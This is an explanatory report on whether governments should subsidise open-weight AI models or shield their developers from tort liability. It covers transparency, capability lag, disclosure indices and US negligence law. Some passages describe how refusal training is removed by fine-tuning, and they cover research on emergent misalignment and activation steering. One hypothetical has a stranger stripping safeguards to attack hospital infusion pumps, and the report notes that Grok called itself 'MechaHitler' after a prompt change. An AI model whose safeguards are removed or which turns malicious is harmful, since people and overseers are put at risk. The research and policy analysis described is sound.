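# Subsidies and liability rules favouring open-weight AI models: effects on transparency, safety and competition

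## Open-weight models and the two policies proposed for them

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and change it. The companies behind some of the best-known AI systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, keep the weights private and sell access. Some lawyers, think tanks and companies want governments to favour open-weight release, either by subsidising it or by making it harder to sue a developer when a published model contributes to harm. They expect this to make AI more transparent and its market more competitive. Critics reply that weights reveal less than people suppose, that nobody can take them back once they are published, and that releasing a model openly does not excuse a developer's carelessness.

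### What a developer publishes

A language model is a long calculation. It converts text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The code for this calculation is fairly short. Most of what makes one model better at chemistry than another lies in the weights, also known as parameters, which are the numbers the calculation multiplies by at each step. The weights usually start as random values. A training program then repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, compares the code to a building's blueprint and the weights to the furniture, which determines how people use the building. Publishing a model's weights means putting the file that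 contains them on a website. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes.

A fully open model comes with its training data, training code and documentation as well as its weights. Few developers release all of these. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, name the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, as one that does.

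Users of a closed model have no access to its weights. They send requests through a chat window or through an application programming interface (API), which connects their software to the developer's. The developer's computers run the model and return the answers, so the developer can log or filter requests, close accounts, and change or withdraw the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own or rented machines, and the developer may never know. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) explains that firms have good reasons to prefer open models, which often cost less and which firms can adapt and run while keeping their data on systems they control. However, users have to find suitable hardware. Some open-weight models fit on a personal device, while others need specialised machines.

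Having the weights also allows fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model. A hospital might train the model on a few thousand of its own discharge letters, for example. Fine-tuning resembles the original training but is far shorter, and it adjusts the weights slightly to fit the new examples. In their economic model of openness rules, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) divide this work between a "generalist", who creates the general-purpose model, and a "specialist", who fine-tunes it for a particular domain or task. Some closed developers also offer fine-tuning as a service, but they keep the resulting weights.

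Developers train their models to decline requests for help with, say, a bioweapon. That training is stored in the weights, and users can often remove it easily by fine-tuning the model, as Hedlin notes.

Nobody can recall published weights. The developer can delete the file from its own page, but copies on other people's disks will still work without any connection to the developer. The developer cannot repair those copies either, and a corrected version helps only the people who choose to download it. A licence may forbid certain uses. Meta's licence for its Llama 3.1 models, for instance, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain separate permission. If someone breaches the licence, the developer can sue but cannot disable the model. Nobel and colleagues point out that an open-weight developer therefore cannot comply with a law that obliges developers to monitor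 and patch a model after release.

### Who publishes open weights, and how far they trail

In late 2026 the strongest open-weight models come from China. Hedlin lists Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Mistral, in France, is the main European publisher. Among American companies, Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, OpenAI released two gpt-oss models in August 2025, and Google DeepMind has its Gemma series.

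Few of these companies release or withhold model weights on principle. The model database of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists several Qwen models that Alibaba offers only through an API. It also shows that Meta, long the leading American publisher of open weights, has not released the weights of its Muse Spark model (April 2026).

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones depend a good deal on the method. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and at four months in May 2026, its newest general figure. The newer figure covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score on its capabilities index, which pools many benchmarks. It then found the most recent date on which the best model in existence was not significantly better than this one. The lag for each day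 is the time since that date, and the published figure is the average of these daily lags.

The test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch AI required an outright higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer estimate, based on a different index compiled by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind, almost twice Kimi's lag.

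The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grows daily until somebody publishes a better open model.

All these estimates of the lag are probably too low. Epoch AI gives two reasons: open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones, and closed developers do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that across 17 benchmarks, open models trailed by four to six months where the test data were public and by eight to ten months where they were private. In cyber capability, open-weight models are six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

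The gap may also widen soon. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware suggested in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall to nine months behind, because the United States had tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese firms, and because closed developers had made it harder to train rival models on their outputs. This forecast relies on press reports, and Raschka's December figures do not yet support it.

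Even by the longer estimates of the lag, an open-weight model gives everyone roughly the capabilities that closed developers' customers had less than a year earlier, with safeguards that users can remove.

### Paying, shielding and leaving alone

A subsidy is public support that lowers somebody's costs, such as a grant, a tax credit or free computing time. It can also be a promise to buy. Hedlin wants the US government to make an "advance market commitment", under which it would set performance and safety criteria and pay a fixed sum to any American developer whose open-weight model meets them. He thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars. He proposes it because some open-weight developers report trouble raising capital, since investors are wary of a product whose central component is free.

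The other policy concerns tort liability, the legal duty to compensate people one has wrongfully harmed, even without a contract. Suppose a swindler fine-tunes a published model and uses it to empty a pensioner's bank account. The pensioner can sue the swindler if she can find him. She might also try to sue the developer, arguing that it took too little care over what it published. A liability shield would bar or limit her claim against the developer. A safe harbour would do the same, but only for developers that had met stated conditions.

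Haiman Wong proposed a version of this in April 2025 in *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate*, published by R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets and limited government. The protection would vary with risk, so the developer of an educational tool, for example, would be broadly protected from claims over misuse by third parties. Wong also suggested tax incentives for start-ups that specialise in checking models, rather than for those that publish them.

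Both policies go further than leaving open models alone. A government leaves open models alone when it neither bans nor licenses them and lets the ordinary law apply. It favours them when it gives their developers money or protection that a closed developer behaving in the same way would not get. Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models*, written for New America's Open Technology Institute, mostly ask governments to leave open models alone. They urge policymakers to avoid export controls, licensing requirements and broad developer liability for downstream harm. Declining to add new liability is a much smaller step than removing existing liability.

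Exemptions are harder to classify. The EU's AI Act exempts some "open-source" models from duties that other models must meet, which Qiu and colleagues describe as encouraging openness. The exemption is a favour to open models if the duties make sense for closed ones, but a partial repeal if the duties never made sense for any model.

American policy has swung between restricting open-weight models and supporting them. Early proposals were restrictive, according to R Street's study. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to certify the safety of their models, and Nobel and colleagues judge that open-weight frontier models could not have met its terms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In July, a federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, had found too little evidence to justify broad restrictions on open weights. By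 December 2024, a bipartisan House task force was calling for federal investment in open-source AI research.

Much of the debate in 2026 has returned to restricting open-weight models. Hedlin reports that some AI safety experts expect a ban before long, and he offers his subsidy as the alternative. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, argue that whoever supplies the foundation for the world's AI development can influence its incentives and norms. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, so they have an interest in the outcome.

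Even if banning American open-weight models would be futile while Chinese ones circulate freely, that alone would not justify spending tens of billions of dollars on the American models or stopping people harmed by them from suing.

### The case in five premises

The positive case for favouring open-weight models comes down to five claims:

1. Publishing weights makes AI more transparent.
2. Developers publish less than is good for society, because others reap much of the benefit and because lawsuits deter them.
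3. Public money or lighter liability would change what developers publish.
4. The added openness does not cost more in misuse than it gains in safety.
5. The added openness strengthens competition.

The claim that developers publish too little rests on externalities, which are harms or benefits to people other than those who decide. Let B be what a developer gains by publishing a model, such as reputation or free improvements from outside programmers. Let C be what publishing costs the developer, chiefly in lost sales, and L the damages it expects to pay. A self-interested developer publishes if B > C + L. But publishing also benefits users and researchers by E and harms the victims of misuse by H. Leaving lawyers' fees aside, damages only move money from developer to victim, so they cancel out for society as a whole, which gains from publication if B + E > C + H.

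Developers publish too little if some models pass the social test but fail the private one. This can happen only when the benefit to outsiders, E, exceeds the uncompensated harm, H − L.

A subsidy adds to B, and so pays the developer for some of E. A liability shield reduces L. Either policy can lead a developer to publish, but the shield does so by leaving victims to bear more of H, and it weakens the developer's incentive to take care.

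Each of the five claims can be false even if the others are true. Outsiders might learn little from the weights. Smith and colleagues stress that weights do not ensure transparency or accountability when other important components stay closed. Developers might also already publish plenty for their own reasons. Smith and colleagues observe that selective openness can help a large firm set technical standards and steer innovation in its favour.

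Subsidies might go to models that would have been released anyway, which economists call the problem of additionality. A liability shield might remove little legal risk, because Nobel and colleagues think that publishing the components of a dangerous system, the least reversible kind of openness, may already carry the least.

The misuse risk of releasing a model is best measured by its marginal risk, meaning how much the release adds to what people could already do with existing models and other tools. This could vary greatly from one model to the next. More open models may not increase competition if a handful of firms control the computing power needed to run and adapt them.

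Some of these failures would damage the case more than others. Transparency and competition are separate benefits, so an advocate who loses the argument for one can still rely on the other. Neither can justify public support that leaves developers' choices unchanged, because the government has then spent its money, or taken away victims' claims, for nothing. The government can at least end a programme that has no effect. If the misuse outweighs the gains, ending the programme will not undo the harm, because other people will already have copies of the weights.

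## What publishing weights reveals and what stays hidden

The first premise is that publishing weights makes AI more transparent. People use "transparent" to mean at least three things: access, disclosure and a record of use. Access means that outsiders can obtain the model and experiment on it. Disclosure means that the developer explains how it built the model, what data it used and how it tested the model. A record of use is public information about what people do with the model after its release and what goes wrong. Publishing weights provides access, but does not by itself provide disclosure or a record of use.

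Publishing a model's weights gives others access to the model, but it provides disclosure only if the developer also chooses to explain its work. It can also make records of use less complete, because the developer cannot log what the model does on other people's computers.

### What researchers can do with the weights

Users of a closed model see its answers, and sometimes the probabilities of a few likely next tokens (words or word fragments). They cannot always tell whether a separate filter altered an answer or whether the developer has replaced the model. With the weights, a researcher can put the same question to exactly the same model a year later, see the probability of every possible next token, and run millions of queries without the developer cutting off access. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, counts this stability among the research benefits of open models, but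 argues that openness should not excuse developers from the law.

Anyone who has the weights can also see the model's intermediate results as it runs. At each layer, the model represents every fragment of text as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to something meaningful, then change the numbers to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

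Soligo, Turner and colleagues did this in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Other researchers had shown earlier that year that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure computer code, can make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in an open-weight Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They then compared the model's average activations when it gave harmful answers with its average activations when it gave acceptable ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction, which we can scale to length one and call v. If h is the list of activations at some point in the calculation, then

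h′ = h − (h · v)v

removes the part of h that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. The researchers applied this correction to other versions of the model, which they had fine-tuned on different bad examples, and it removed much of the misbehaviour there as well. Different kinds of bad training therefore seem to produce much the same change inside the model. The experiment involves overwriting activations in the middle of a calculation, which closed developers do not let their customers do.

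Fine-tuning is also useful for testing. When a model refuses to discuss pathogens, testers cannot tell from the refusals how much information about them it could provide. A tester who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing and then measure this.

Researchers who have a model's weights can study its behaviour, but they can learn only part of how training produced it. Smith and colleagues mention that users found DeepSeek's model does not discuss Tiananmen Square. Anyone with the weights can measure how often it refuses, and in which languages. They can also learn something about the cause. If a little fine-tuning on unrelated material restores accurate answers, the model learned the facts first and the refusals later. But the weights contain no record of who wanted the refusals or which documents the developer removed before training.

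Meta's Llama models are another example. Their weights had been public for well over a year when, in January 2025, newly unredacted documents from a copyright lawsuit showed that Meta had trained its AI on a pirated collection of books, a case that Nobel and colleagues cite. A liability shield that covered such suits would therefore reduce transparency somewhat.

### The other components

Nobel and colleagues divide an AI system into eight components, each of which can be more or less open. Besides the weights, these are computing hardware, data, source code, system prompts, operational controls and records, the application, and the people who build the system.

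Of these, data probably matter most for disclosure. Outsiders can search a public dataset for private information, copyrighted text or illegal material. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a public dataset that developers of image generators widely used. Nobody outside Alibaba can run that search on the data behind its Qwen3 model. Access to the data would also help show whether a model had seen a benchmark's answers in advance. Even a published dataset may not fully show how it was made, since developers often use unpublished models to decide which pages to keep.

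Source code comes in two parts. Inference code runs the finished model and reveals its architecture. Training code shows how the model learned from its data, so that others can repeat the training and check the result. Developers rarely share the training code, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises Stanford's annual AI Index.

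Details of the hardware let outsiders estimate how much money and electricity training used, and so check a developer's claims about either. Access to hardware also limits how useful the other components are. A university that cannot afford the machines to run a very large model gains little from permission to download it.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives with each user's message. It is separate from the weights, and editing it can quickly change a model's behaviour. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the prompt of its chatbot Grok to encourage "politically incorrect" claims, and within days Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI publishes Grok's prompts, so outsiders could connect the two events. Anthropic also publishes Claude's prompts, although it keeps the weights private.

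Operational controls are the filters and monitoring tools used with a deployed model. Operational records include documentation, such as the "model card" that often accompanies a release, and the logs generated as people use the system. Logs are the best evidence of how a model behaves outside the laboratory, because testers cannot anticipate everything the public will try.

Users interact with the model through an application, which includes the interface, the memory of earlier conversations and the connections to other software. Two products with identical weights can behave very differently because their applications differ, so auditing the weights is not enough to audit the product. It also helps to know who made the important decisions and who was in a position to object.

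In an appendix, Nobel and colleagues check ten well-known models for most of these components. They count a component as private if they could not find it in the places where developers usually publish. Four of the ten give a good idea of the range:

| Component | Qwen3 (Alibaba) | R1 (DeepSeek) | Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public | Public | Public | Private |
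| Inference code | Public | Public | Public | Private |
| Training code | Private | Private | Public | Private |
| Training data | Private | Private | Partly open | Private |
| Type of training hardware | Private | Disclosed | Disclosed | Private |
| Logs and performance records | Private | Private | Private | Private |

Six of the ten models have public weights. For all of those six except Nvidia's Nemotron, the developer keeps both the training data and the training code private. None of the ten has public logs.

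For the open models, logs are missing partly because the weights were released. But DeepSeek and Alibaba also offer their models through their own services, and could publish some information about what they see there.

### How much developers disclose

The table leaves out the long safety reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish with their models, so it understates how much Anthropic discloses about Claude 4. These reports describe the risks each company tested for and the precautions it took. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compare such disclosures in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, now in its third edition.

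*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build the company's flagship model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and how the company released it, and 36 concern what happens after release. Publishing the weights earns one point. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89 per cent of the time. The companies could then contest the results.

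The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41. The researchers made the test harder between the two editions and kept only nine of the old indicators unchanged, so the fall exaggerates any real decline.

The average scores support the premise, but the medians do not. The five companies with open-weight flagships average 50 points and the eight with closed ones average 35, while the medians are 32 and 37 respectively. The open group's average is higher only because of IBM (95) and AI21 Labs (66). The rest of that group is DeepSeek (32), Meta (31) and Alibaba (26). The closed group consists of Writer (72), Anthropic (46), Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35), Mistral (18), Midjourney (14) and xAI (14).

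Whom a company sells to predicts its transparency score better than whether its models are open. IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon sell their models mainly to other businesses, and three of them take the top three places. Wan and colleagues suggest that a firm which builds a product on someone else's model takes on the model's risks, and so has reason to ask about its data and tests. Among the other nine companies, which all have a consumer app, open and closed developers score nearly the same, averaging 30 and 28 points.

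The Index gives little reason to think that a developer who publishes weights will disclose more about everything else. Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report (Stanford University, 2025). However, thirteen companies are too few for firm conclusions, and the scores are for flagship models as of May 2025, all of which are now old.

Open and closed developers also disclose different things. The next table shows the share of indicators that each of five companies met in some of the Index's categories.

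| Category | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Computing power used in training | 11% | 44% | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| How the company acquired its data | 17% | 17% | 33% | 25% | 8% |
| Size and make-up of the data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Risks | 0% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Precautions built into the model | 0% | 20% | 0% | 80% | 80% |
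| Usage data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Monitoring after release | 0% | 0% | 29% | 57% | 71% |

The three open developers do best on basic facts, such as the model's size and architecture, many of which anyone could work out from the weights. They do somewhat better on computing power and data size. The two closed developers are far ahead on risks, precautions and what happens after release. Anthropic, for example, has published an analysis of a million conversations with Claude.

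Some information about the use of open models comes from intermediaries. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, publishes how much traffic each one receives. In August 2026, eight of its ten busiest models were open-weight, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Such figures show how much people use these models, but not what they use them for or what harm results.

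### Safety reports and fully open models

A major weakness of safety reports is that readers have to take the developer's word for them. Anthropic and OpenAI publish the results of their risk tests when they release a model, but of the 13 companies in the Index, only IBM publishes the code and prompts that others would need to repeat such tests. None of the 13 adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with the benchmarks on which it reports scores. Wan and colleagues think that reporting risks could increase a company's exposure to lawsuits, which gives developers a reason to keep quiet about them.

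Outsiders who have a model's weights can run new risk tests without asking anyone's permission. If Alibaba had written a favourable safety report on Qwen3, outsiders could have checked much of it. They can check far less of Anthropic's report on Claude 4, because Anthropic has not released the weights. But outsiders who have weights and no report must start from scratch, because they do not know which dangers the developer looked for or which precautions it tried and abandoned.

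A model's weights and technical report can't show what text it was trained on. Outsiders need a fully open model for that, such as the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). In 2025 Ai2 released OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages in the training text that match an OLMo model's answer word for word. Users can then see whether the model copied the answer. Outsiders couldn't build the same tool for Alibaba's Qwen3 or DeepSeek's R1 because they don't have the training text.

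Some safety research can't be done with a finished model's weights because it requires changing the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an open model would be harder to misuse if its training data left out material on biological threats. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with the dangerous material filtered out. They then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the missing subject. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text.

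Full openness is rare among large models, but Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. IBM met all 34 of the Index's indicators on resources, and put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, a small sum for this industry. Developers disclose the least about computing power for the models that probably used the most. This could mean that developers gain more from secrecy when the stakes are higher, or that the largest ones face little pressure to disclose more.

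### Letting outsiders in without publishing

Closed developers could permit much of the same research by giving selected outsiders access to the weights. OpenAI's staff have already done such research on GPT-4o, a closed model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues studied the same effect as Soligo and colleagues. They compared GPT-4o's activations before and after harmful fine-tuning and identified a pattern that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the model misbehave, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour. Their conclusions were similar to those of Soligo and colleagues, who worked on a model they had downloaded.

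Since autumn 2026 a few outsiders have had comparable access. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR and three other organisations. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

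Placing an evaluator inside the company could reveal more about a model and how it is used than publishing the weights would. The evaluator may be able to examine training runs, internal incidents and monitoring systems, which are not included with downloaded weights. This arrangement also avoids the risk of giving everyone a copy that can't be recalled.

Giving selected evaluators special access is in some respects a poor substitute for publishing weights. The company chooses the evaluators, and a small group can pursue only a few ideas. Researchers without access who doubt the findings cannot repeat the work. Access agreements can also lapse, whereas nobody can take published weights away from a researcher who has them. Outsiders may not know how much access exists. Wan and colleagues found that only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they gave anyone specialised access and to how many.

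Supervised access clearly could have been enough for the work on harmful fine-tuning above, if OpenAI or another developer had agreed. For *Deep Ignorance*, it would have required a company to train several models to an outsider's specification, which is a lot to ask. Both projects were easier to check because other researchers could obtain similar models. The main drawback of relying on open weights is that the models trail the best closed ones by some months, so results may not carry over to the systems that worry people most.

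### What counts as open source

Advocates and companies often call open-weight models "open source", a term programmers have used for decades for software whose source code anyone may read, change and share. The term fits AI poorly because a model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, and therefore on its training data, rather than on its code.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition for software, published a separate one for AI in October 2024. An open-source AI system must let people use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. The difficult part was the data. Smith and colleagues explain that the definition does not require developers to release all their training data, only "sufficiently detailed information" about them. Some people think this is too weak, because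 they regard data as the true source code of a model. Others reply that privacy, licences and the consent of the people in the data can make full release impossible. (The appendix by Nobel and colleagues shows the definition as requiring the data themselves under a permissive licence, which overstates it.)

Even this compromise requires more than weights. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that weights alone do not give people enough access to use, study, share and modify a system. A rival scheme, the Model Openness Framework, placed DeepSeek R1 in Class III, the lowest of its three classes. DeepSeek had released the weights and described its training methods, but had not released the data.

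The EU's AI Act sets an easier test. It treats a model more lightly if the licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Developers don't have to release the training data or fine-tuning methods to qualify, and Nobel and colleagues criticise the Act for rewarding such limited openness. However, the Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training data. Wan and colleagues expect this requirement to improve disclosure, with penalties for non-compliance available from August 2026.

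Because the term is so loose, companies can claim credit for openness while withholding important parts of a model, a practice that critics call openwashing. Meta promoted Llama as open source although its licence restricts who may use the model and for what. According to Smith and colleagues, neither the OSI nor the EU recognises Llama 2 as open source. Atkinson, who worked as a lawyer for Ai2 until January 2025, divides developers that claim to be open into the "mostly open", which are Ai2, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, and the "mostly closed", which include Meta, Alibaba, Google, Mistral and xAI.

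Openwashing is common, at least by the stricter definitions. In a survey that Nobel and colleagues cite, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse examined 40 text generators whose makers described them as open, and found that roughly a third offered the weights but little or no detail about anything else. In August 2026 Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of the data that the OSI asks for. Mozilla prints the OSI's older definition of open-source software beside this result, so it is unclear exactly which standard it applied, but the finding fits what Nobel and colleagues report.

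The Open Source Initiative (OSI) points out that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report carry an OSI-approved licence. Such a licence gives people broad rights over whatever the developer has published, but it does not oblige the developer to publish anything more.

### What a reward for weights alone would buy

A government could pay every developer who publishes weights, or protect them from lawsuits, and ask for nothing else. The developers of Qwen3, R1 and Llama 4 could all have met that condition without telling the public anything about their data. Outsiders would get more models to test, take apart and compare without the developer's permission. This gain in access would be larger if the reward led developers to release models more capable than those already available for download.

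The public would still not know what data the models were trained on, whether that data included benchmark answers, or what their developers had found and chosen not to disclose. It would also learn little about how people used the models. A closed developer that published thorough risk tests and let METR's staff into its offices would receive nothing, even though it might have told the public more.

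A government that wants transparency could also pay for the missing components. Some would cost developers little, such as publishing the code and prompts behind their safety tests, or measuring how much their training data overlap with the benchmarks they quote. Publishing all the training data is a much bigger demand, since it can violate people's privacy and invite copyright claims. A searchable index of the data, or inspection by an outside auditor, might provide some of the same transparency.

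Nobel and colleagues suggest setting such conditions separately for each component. A public agency could require open documentation when it buys an AI system, for example, even if the model stays proprietary. Hedlin's proposed payment for American open-weight models already comes with performance and safety criteria, and a government could add disclosure. The condition would have to be specific, because a developer that only has to call its model "open source" will choose the least demanding definition.

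## How tort law treats a developer who publishes weights

The second premise is partly that developers publish too little because they fear having to pay damages. Whether that fear is justified depends on tort law. In the United States, state judges have made most of this law case by case, often guided by the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of the law. No general rule exempts software, so the ordinary rules apply to AI developers unless a legislature changes them.

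Suppose a firm publishes the weights of a model that is good at finding flaws in software. The firm trained the model to refuse to attack real systems, but a stranger downloads the weights, removes the refusals by fine-tuning, and uses the model to write an attack on a hospital's infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into patients' veins. One pump gives a patient ten times her dose and permanently injures her. The stranger is liable, but nobody can find him, so the patient sues the firm.

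### Negligence

To win in negligence, the patient must prove that the firm owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach in fact caused her injury, that the link between them was close enough for a court to hold the firm responsible, and that she suffered a kind of damage that courts compensate.

The default rule on duty favours the patient, because anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm must ordinarily take reasonable care, even towards strangers. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, applies this rule to open release but notes that judges can make exceptions for policy reasons. They have held, for instance, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences. The firm would compare publishing a model to selling a car. The patient might cite a 2008 case in which Florida's supreme court held that an organisation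 storing anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and killing with it, a comparison that fits better the more dangerous the model is.

Some people in the industry think developers of general-purpose models should not be liable for misuse. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, has argued that only specific applications should create liability. Ramakrishnan calls complete immunity indefensible but does not settle how far developers' duty should extend.

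Giving a model away does little to protect a firm from liability, because a free release can still be careless. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, traces the idea that open-source developers deserve special treatment to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits.

Breach depends on what a reasonable developer would have done. One common test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. If a precaution costs c and lowers the probability of a harm of size D from p₀ to p₁, omitting it looks careless when

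c < (p₀ − p₁) × D.

Suppose $300,000 of extra testing would have cut the chance of a $50 million disaster from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The testing would have prevented $1 million of expected harm, so the firm should have paid for it. Juries rarely get such precise figures, but the reasoning is similar.

Following industry custom is not a complete defence. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat unfit for lack of a working radio. Most tugs had none, but the court reasoned that a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could save. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to argue that voluntary AI safety standards can already influence what courts consider reasonable.

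An open-weight developer has to take nearly all its precautions before publication. The firm could have removed the refusals itself to test what the model would do without them, or filtered its training data. It could also have let hospitals and equipment makers use the model first, to find and fix their own flaws, or kept the weights private. It could not simply rely on the refusals because, as Ramakrishnan notes, researchers have not yet found safeguards that reliably survive fine-tuning. The patient's best argument is probably that the firm should not have published this model, or not yet.

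The firm would reply that publication helped researchers and competitors. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability largely because it lets courts take more account of such benefits to outsiders. A court deciding whether a developer was careless can therefore already count in its favour the externality that advocates of open models cite (E in the opening section).

Factual cause is harder for the patient to prove. She first has to show which model the stranger used. If he ran it on his own computer, no developer has a log of what he did, and the attack code may not show which model produced it. She also has to show that she would not have been harmed if the firm had taken care. If she claims the firm tested too little, she needs evidence that more testing would have led it to withhold or change the model.

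Courts sometimes ease this second burden. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that when an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. The patient could use this reasoning to connect the missing tests with the attack, but it would help her less in identifying the model. The firm might also argue that its release added little marginal risk because the stranger would otherwise have used a rival's open model. It is hard to predict how a court would receive this argument, though judges may not want to excuse a careless supplier just because another one was available.

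The next requirement, proximate cause, is harder to establish when a criminal's act comes between the firm's conduct and the patient's injury. Nobel and colleagues think open developers may escape liability here by arguing that they gave up control of the model and cannot be blamed for failing to build in safeguards that nobody could remove. Under the Restatement, however, a crime does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

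The firm could not have stopped the stranger on the day of the attack, but its lack of control is also a weaker defence because it chose to publish the weights, knowing that people can remove refusals. The defence is more convincing when the misuse was hard to foresee. General-purpose models have so many uses that, as Ramakrishnan accepts, their developers cannot anticipate every abuse, but an attack on a computer system is an obvious abuse of a model that finds security flaws.

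The last element is damage, and bodily injury clearly qualifies. Purely financial loss often does not, because the economic loss rule generally bars people from recovering it in tort. The pensioner in the opening section, whose bank account a swindler emptied, could therefore fail on this element, which the patient would satisfy. Ramakrishnan wants courts to allow more claims for economic and emotional injury, but only where the model itself behaves much like a human wrongdoer.

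### Licence terms and free speech

Open licences almost always state that the developer supplies the model "as is", without warranties, and accepts no liability. Such a clause can bind people who accept the licence. If the model had wiped the stranger's own disk, the firm could have relied on the clause against him. The patient never accepted the licence, so the clause is no defence against her claim.

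The clause matters more within the supply chain. If a hospital software company builds the model into its product and later has to compensate a customer, the licence may prevent it from recovering the money from the developer. The licence may also forbid criminal use, which could help the developer show that it took some care, although a ban it cannot enforce is a weak precaution.

These disclaimers may not always hold, even between the parties. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay wary of expanding liability, notes that American courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical products in the twentieth century and predicts that software's protection will erode too.

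Open developers may also have a defence in the constitutional right to free speech. In *Bernstein*, a 1990s dispute over encryption software, a federal court treated source code as speech. Nobel and colleagues think courts might extend this to weights and so limit how far the law can regulate their publication. Lawyers disagree about whether courts should, since weights are numbers that people run rather than read.

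### Products liability

The patient could also sue under products liability, which applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute defective products. Under the strictest form of products liability, she would not need to prove that the firm was careless. But she would have to show that the model is a product, that the firm distributed it commercially, and that it was defective.

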